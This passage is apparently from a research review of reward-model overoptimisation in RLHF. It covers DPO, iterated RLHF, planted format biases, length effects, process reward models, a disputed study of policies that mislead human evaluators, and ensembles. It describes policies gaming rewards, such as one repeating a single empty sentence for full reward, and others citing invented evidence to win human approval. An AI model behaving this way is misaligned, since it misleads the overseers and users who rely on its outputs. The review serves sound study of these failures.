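Direct alignment methods such as DPO also overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset, rather than with a gold reward model. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates generally rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

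Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The results therefore support the hump shape more than the logarithm. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses rather than an ever larger one.

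A policy can go wrong even without a separate reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one label ranking A above B, one ranking B above A, and none involving C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the training loss is lowest whenever the new policy also does so. Probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent for A, B and C meet this condition, and so do 1, 1 and 98 per cent. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that almost never writes C and one that almost always does. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this result and argue that real preference data also leave the policy underdetermined, because they cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

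Fresh responses from the policy would reveal the drift towards C, but direct alignment methods usually train on a fixed dataset. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty when the pairs come from the current policy. When the pairs come from the reference policy, this holds only while the two policies are close, so the built-in penalty weakens as the current policy moves away from the reference.

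Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair by how likely the current policy is to write it. If the policy now writes both responses half as often as the reference policy did, the pair's weight is a quarter. They report less overoptimisation with these weights, especially when the penalty is weak. Reweighting can't supply a label for C, which is in none of the pairs.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

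Iterated RLHF addresses that gap by collecting labels on the policy's latest responses, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and $d$ = 10, one round gives a gain of 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

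Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence.

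Training the reward model on the pooled labels from every round worked best. Pooling gives it more data as well as fresher data, but Wolf and colleagues also tested a reward model trained only on the newest labels. It had no more data than the first one and still did much better, so fresh responses help even without extra data. However, the first reward model was probably weak. It learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models hardly beat guessing when trained on fewer than 2,000. Later rounds may help less when a developer starts with a good reward model.

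The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimised did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes short rounds that divide a fixed distance between them, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough for the first to damage the policy. It does suggest that a better reward model cannot easily repair a policy that has overoptimised against an earlier one.

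Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

### Errors that the gold model shares

The riddle about holes shows a weakness of the whole design, which is that the gold model's scores can differ from people's judgments. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, although the sponge is the usual answer. By the gold model's scores, best-of-30,000 improved on best-of-10, but most people would say it replaced the right answer with a strange one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

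A second judge can expose some of these errors, but only where the two judges make different mistakes. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) treats a policy as hacked if it improves according to the gold model but gets worse according to GPT-4.

Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are harder to find, and they make a simulation's results too optimistic. Suppose a policy learns to write longer answers that are 0.3 worse, while both models add 0.5 for the extra length. Both scores rise by 0.2, so the simulation records an improvement.

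Models from the same family are more likely to share errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words related to agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion, such as warmth towards others. The underlying language models already had the same biases. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and all their proxies from GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies, which are less likely to share errors, though models from different developers can still learn the same errors from similar text.

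Recent work still faces the problem of tendencies shared by the gold model and its proxies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model and proxies from the same Qwen3 family. It notes that shared tendencies may explain part of the advantage it found for proxies that, like the gold model, give only a verdict. It proposes comparing the gold model's verdicts with those of the same model before fine-tuning, on human-written stories and on responses from early and late in training. If the two agreed more on the late responses, that would suggest the gold model was relying on tendencies it had before it learned from human votes.

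*AlpacaFarm* (2023) supports the basic pattern with data from real people. It reports that policies overoptimised when they learned from human preferences, and also when they learned from simulated annotators that disagreed with one another as people do. Policies that learned from a single GPT-4 prompt did not overoptimise, even though that prompt matched human majorities more closely. Disagreement between annotators isn't necessary for overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues' labels contained none and their policies still overoptimised. But a developer who tested a method only with labels from that one prompt would have missed a failure that appeared with human labels.

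## Experiments that follow reward errors into the trained policy

A reward model's error affects users only if a policy trained on that reward model learns the error. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, made an early attempt to check whether this happens. They trained two policies on reward models that differed in how well they matched answers to questions.

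### Matching answers to questions

The Contrast Instructions test uses pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. A reward model shows *response consistency* if it scores "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" as an answer to the RAM question. It shows *instruction consistency* if it scores "Random Access Memory" higher as an answer to the RAM question than to the ROM question. The test checks whether a model fails to react when a small change in wording changes the meaning, which is the opposite of brittleness.

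The test examples came from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and tweet paraphrasing. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6 per cent on response consistency and 49.4 per cent on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50. The human baseline, about 82 per cent on both, came from three of the researchers judging 100 examples.

Two remedies helped a little. One replaces words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised the two figures to 57.3 and 54.1 per cent.

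For the policy experiment, Shen and colleagues instead fine-tuned a reward model directly on examples in the test's format. They trained one policy on this model and another on a standard reward model. Raters then compared the two policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange. They preferred the policy trained on the fine-tuned reward model, which was more consistent, 42.2 per cent of the time and the other policy 31.1 per cent of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

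| Raters' judgement (%) | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Factuality | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Answers accepted | 44 | 52 |
| Answers rejected | 26 | 28 |

Of the first three measures, only usefulness clearly improved. This is a little odd, because a reward model that has learned to match answers to questions should mainly improve relevance. Relevance was already above 92 per cent, so it had little room to rise, but the fine-tuning may also have improved the reward model in some other way. Training a third policy on a reward model given the same amount of extra fine-tuning on ordinary examples would have helped to separate these explanations.

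### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

A reward error is easier to trace when the experimenter has planted it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for bold text and lists. They first removed the examples containing the format under study from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted one as preferred.

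Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51.0 per cent of the time and the one with bold text 57.5 per cent, on 200 test pairs for each format. Adding pairs equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, or about 500 at most, raised these rates to 77.5 and 88.0 per cent. So few were probably enough because the remaining data contained no formatted responses to contradict them. In ordinary preference data, where formatted responses sometimes lose, 500 pairs might have much less effect.

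Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to select answers and train policies. With a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, increasing n in best-of-n sampling raised the share of a Llama model's answers containing bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share containing lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. For training, they started from a model that used less formatting and compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO split the same number of prompts into three rounds, with fresh responses in each.

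| Policy | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO increased formatting far more than offline DPO did, even though both used the same number of prompts. Once a policy learns to write more bold text, its next batch of responses contains more of it, which the reward model then scores highly.

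The win rates rose, and more formatting does not necessarily make answers worse. However, the planted bias may account for part of the gain, because the win rates in the table correct for length but not for formatting. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in format, it favoured bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and lists 75.8 per cent, counting each tie as half. Scores in school mathematics, where formatting does not affect the score, changed by less than four points in either direction.

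The table can't show how much of the extra formatting came from the planted pairs, because policies trained without planted bias also used a lot of formatting. Other teams trained two such policies from the same starting model, and these used bold text in 41.5 and 7.9 per cent of answers and lists in 48.7 and 57.4 per cent. The comparison between reward models is better evidence, because those with planted pairs generally increased formatting more than the one without, which also increased it, under both best-of-n and offline DPO.

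### How much of the reward gain came from length

Policies also learn to write longer answers when no one has planted a bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B policies with PPO on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the reward gain came from length. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences generated by a language model.

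In one experiment, researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Suppose answers of about 110 tokens score 1.0 and answers of about 210 tokens score 2.0, before and after training. If training moves the policy from the shorter length to the longer one, its average reward rises by 1.0 but doesn't change within either band, so length explains all of the improvement.

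| Preferences | Average length, before and after (tokens) | Gain in reward | Share of gain within length bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 53 |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 27 |

The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share rose to 15 per cent, but the total gain was only 0.20.

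Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5 and an answer of 156 tokens gets 1. Language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting policies to the untrained ones 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58, 58 and 63 per cent. By this measure, the learned reward models added almost nothing to what a word counter could do.

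This result doesn't show that the improvement came only from length, or that the judges just liked long answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with useful description.

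They also changed the preference data, which gives a better test of cause. They discarded some pairs so that longer and shorter responses were equally likely to be preferred at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between the reward model's scores and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data was only 52.6 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing.

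On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation with length. Adding pairs with responses to unrelated prompts lowered it from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers were 112 tokens long, compared with 94 under the standard reward model. A weaker correlation with length therefore does not guarantee shorter answers.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

The reward models discussed so far score a finished response. A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution, given the question and the steps before it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds. A Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, so the paper used its score for the last step as the reward. A Qwen model is built to find the first mistake, so the paper used its lowest step score. If the four steps of a solution scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the reward would be 0.6 by the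 first method and 0.3 by the second.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The process reward model supplied the reward, and they also tracked how many final answers were correct. With the Skywork reward model, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent.

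With the Qwen model, reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model had been trained to find mistakes, and it gave this sentence a full score because a sentence with no mathematics has no mathematical errors.

The Qwen run clearly damaged the policy, which stopped attempting the problems. The Skywork run is harder to interpret because the policy could solve almost none of these problems to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall and training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. Reward rose about eightfold without any useful improvement in accuracy, but the run doesn't show what the same reward model would do to a policy that could already solve many of the problems.

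Tiwari and colleagues used rephrasing to find out what the policy was being rewarded for. They rewrote the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, changing the wording but keeping the mathematics. If the reward came from the mathematics, the rewritten solutions should score the same. If it came from the wording, the score should fall. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one averaged 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472. The researchers therefore attributed this share of the gain to style:

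$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate lacks a control because the paper does not report scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. The share due to the trained policy's style would be about 38 per cent if rephrasing had also lowered those scores by 0.02, and about 48 per cent if it had raised them by 0.02. An earlier test in the paper suggests a correction of roughly this size, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered scores by 0.02 on average, though that test used a larger Skywork model than the one used in training.

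The other 57 per cent of the gain survived rephrasing, but correct solutions can't explain much of it, because the policy solved almost none of its training problems. Rephrasing preserves the number of steps, the equations and the general shape of a solution, and the reward model may favour those too. The 43 per cent is best understood as a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from wording. The share that came from something other than correct mathematics was probably much larger.

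The small effect of rephrasing on ordinary solutions suggests that a reward model can look stable on reworded text, as in the static tests of *reWordBench*, and still give a large bonus to wording that a policy discovers in training. A second test in the paper was similarly misleading. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On new problems, these strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.287 to 0.245. The Qwen model looked safer by this test, yet the policy reached its maximum reward with a single empty sentence.

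### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that a policy that fools a reward model can also fool people. They used PPO to train policies on two tasks. In one, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then hired people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

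For the questions, the experiments used two learned reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This rule was based on a pilot study in which people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Training on each of the three rewards barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the output.

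| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | People's error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained policy were right less often than chance. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain it either. The trained policies' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

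Researchers who later re-examined the code found that the question-answering policy could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to choose the correct answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but not check it against the text.

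The re-examination repeated one of the three cases, question answering with the general reward model. Under the original setup, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. The researchers then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, supplied the full passages, asked for reasoning before the answer and revised the reward model's prompt. With these changes, reward and accuracy both rose, and accuracy passed 70 per cent.

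The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional and meant to imitate real supervisors, who often lack the time to check a long article. The team had not prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. The critics answered that the paper does not mention these limits and presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline.

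The critics are right that the question-answering results are limited evidence about RLHF in general. When the policy can't produce the correct answers and the reward model can't check them, the policy can only improve by making its answers sound better. But the setup is a fair model of real cases where a policy gets questions beyond its knowledge and the people rating it can't verify the answers.

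The re-examination leaves two questions open. When the researchers cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the right answers, but does not by itself explain why accuracy originally fell. The researchers also did not repeat the human study. Because a policy can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, their results do not show whether people would still have approved more wrong answers.

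This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two software tests rather than a learned reward model, so the result shows that optimising a weak check can produce errors that people miss, but not that a policy will exploit the errors of a reward model trained on preferences.

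### Which designs establish cause

An experimenter can show that a reward error caused a policy's behaviour only by changing the error, keeping the rest of the training the same and comparing the resulting policies. The planted format bias experiment comes closest to this, because the researchers knew exactly which pairs they had added. Balancing the Stack data comes nearly as close, but it also reduced the amount of training data. The Contrast Instructions experiment compared two reward models, but extra fine-tuning could have changed more than their consistency.

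A graph in which reward rises while accuracy stays flat is weaker evidence that a flawed reward is the cause, because the policy may instead have been too weak for the task or never received the information it needed. Training a second policy on correctness itself helps to distinguish these explanations, because if that policy improves, the task was learnable. Policies that Wen and colleagues trained this way gave more correct answers and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was at least part of the cause.

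Even a well-matched comparison needs repeated runs, because two policies can differ by chance in training. Shen and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model. The section on ensembles covers policies trained on reward models that differ only in their random seeds. Those policies give a better idea of how large such chance differences can be.

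## Trials of reward-model ensembles

A *reward-model ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models into a single reward. If one of five models wrongly gives a stock phrase a high score, the other four can cancel most of the error. The error remains if all five overrate the phrase.

### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. The median and the minimum are less sensitive to a single very high score. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

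$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the scores, $\bar r$ is their mean and λ sets the size of the penalty. An invented example shows how the rules differ. Response A has a true quality of 1.3, while B and C have a true quality of 1.0. One model badly overrates B, and all five overrate C.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus penalty (λ = 0.5) |
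|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 4.0 | 1.60 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| C | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean puts B ahead of A, and the other three rules put A ahead of B. Every rule puts C first.

These rules also need the models to share a zero point. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt without changing the loss. Suppose one model gives two answers 10 and 11 while another gives them 2 and 1. The minimum is the second model's score for both answers, so the first model has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fixed this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small term to the loss, $\eta\,(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.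 *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

### How much averaging can help

The earlier best-of-16 calculation gave quality and error a variance of 1 each, and the chosen response had an expected quality of 1.25. With $k$ models whose errors each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

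$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

More models shrink the second term but never the first.

| Models | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected quality from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

A perfect reward model would give 1.77. Five models with independent errors close about 70 per cent of the gap between a single model and a perfect one, but five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 close only a tenth of it, and adding another 95 such models makes almost no difference.

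A developer can't determine ρ from the scores, because close agreement can mean either that the models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. In this example, errors with a correlation of 0.8 make the models' scores correlate at 0.9, but much more accurate models, with independent errors of variance 0.11, would produce the same score correlation.

### The claim that ensembles eliminate overoptimisation

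Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a gold-reward simulation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the main proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different seeds. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

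In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores beat the average for single reward models by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Taking the minimum or penalising variance led to no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy, as one would expect from response B.

Percentages of a gold score are hard to interpret because the score has no natural unit. The ensembles' advantage looks more modest in head-to-head comparisons from the same experiment. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by each type of ensemble had a higher gold score than a single model's about 58 per cent of the time.

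Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising the variance of its scores reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in gold score. The scores held up when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and the policy trained on it ended with a considerably lower gold score.

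Disagreement between the five proxies helps to explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean, but by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. So training on the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the proxies disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Coste and colleagues also ran best-of-n with each of the five proxies separately. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trained five reward models and kept the one with the lowest loss therefore could not be sure of avoiding overoptimisation, which is a good argument for using all five.

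"Eliminated" here means only that the gold score did not fall within the range tested. In one printed example, the prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model names Seattle-Tacoma, then repeatedly calls it "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty avoids the worst of the repetition, but places the airport "about 70 miles east of the city", when it is about 14 miles south. One example proves little about the average answer, but it shows that a policy can pass the test for overoptimisation and still write confident falsehoods.

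### How large should the penalty be?

In most of Coste and colleagues' experiments, the exact value of λ mattered little. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to derive it instead of tuning it. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The resulting reward is

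$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where β sets the cost. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Scores in a real ensemble may not be normally distributed. For response B, the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.21, while the matching variance penalty gives 0.88. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify the second value, because it is lower than all five scores. Five scores are also too few to measure disagreement well, and by their calculation the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula also depends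 on finer details of the score distribution, which are even harder to estimate from a few scores.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the KL penalty's weight as β, so that developers have one less number to choose. With Coste and colleagues' KL weight of 0.01, this would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Hahami and colleagues allow for separate values, and the link to the KL weight still needs testing because their paper contains no training experiments.

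The derivation penalises uncertain responses because it assumes we should guard against the worst case, which seems sensible when training pushes the policy towards overrated responses. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself imply a penalty. A Bayesian version of the same calculation raises the reward of uncertain responses, since they might be very good.

### Twenty-five reward models that disagree

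Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied why reward models differ. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

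The trials covered three tasks. In two of them, summarising Reddit posts and conversing as an assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. In the third, summarising news articles, they learned to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 responses, their choices differed 55 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on model size and task (Reddit summaries or conversations). Models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds differed 31 to 45 per cent of the time. Random choices would differ 94 per cent of the time, so both kinds of pair agreed much more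 often than chance.

When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher on average than an unselected summary. The average improvement was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under a differently pretrained model. The rest is not necessarily real improvement, because all these models learned from the same preference data and may share mistakes.

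Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries at intervals during PPO and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, particularly with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. This is direct evidence that a policy moves towards text that its reward model scores differently than other reward models do.

### Pretraining seeds make better ensembles

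Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a *fine-tune ensemble* share one pretraining seed, while each member of a *pretrain ensemble* has a different one. Each ensemble selected the answer with the highest mean score from 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for conversations. The table shows how often the selected answers beat ordinary answers from the supervised model, as judged by a larger T5 reward model.

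| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model (%) | Fine-tune ensemble (%) | Pretrain ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Conversations | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Conversations | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Conversations | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

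The order is the same in every row, but the gains are moderate. Five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on conversations. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do as well by training one larger reward model.

The rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference. With the largest pretrain ensemble, the win rate on summaries was 90.0 per cent for the mean and 88.3 per cent for the minimum, with the median and a penalty based on the standard deviation in between. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only on summaries, in some ensembles of the two smaller sizes of reward model.

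Ensembles mattered more in PPO, where the policy moves much further from its starting point. The next table shows the judge's average score for conversations when the reward came from 220-million-parameter models, again using the mean.

| Weight of KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

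With a strong penalty, the single reward model, the fine-tune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble score nearly the same. As the penalty weakens, the single model's score collapses first, followed by the fine-tune ensemble's. The pretrain ensemble reaches a higher peak, but its score also falls at the weakest penalty. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles show no such fall by this measure.

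This judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a separate Google language model, to compare answers obtained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but its judgments showed more reward hacking under PPO than the first judge's had, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. Evidently, a judge that shares training data with the reward models can make a fix for reward hacking look more effective than it is. The study did not include human evaluation of the trained policies.

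### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues found five undesirable patterns in the policies' outputs that ensembles did not prevent. On conversations, about half of the policy's answers were in list format by the end of training, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its members. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them.

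Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. On news articles, by contrast, the summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

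Some of these changes may be harmless. People often like lists, and nobody asked users whether they minded these. The change to the news summaries is more clearly harmful, because leaving out numbers makes a summary less informative, however consistent it is. In every case, the policy moved far outside the preference data because all the reward models scored the same feature highly, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalise.

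Disagreement can also grow too slowly to help. Suppose five models have learned from short answers to reward length, and add 0.009, 0.0095, 0.010, 0.0105 and 0.011 points per word. Their scores spread further apart as answers get longer, but all keep rising, so the mean, the median and the minimum all reward extra words without limit. With λ at 0.5, the increase in the variance penalty from adding a word exceeds the increase in the mean score only beyond 20,000 words.

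Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Strong optimisation can push a policy into those distant regions, where all the reward models extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers disagree partly in emphasis. Both found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and neither found that ensembles made a KL penalty unnecessary in PPO. The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from differences in what the experiments could detect.

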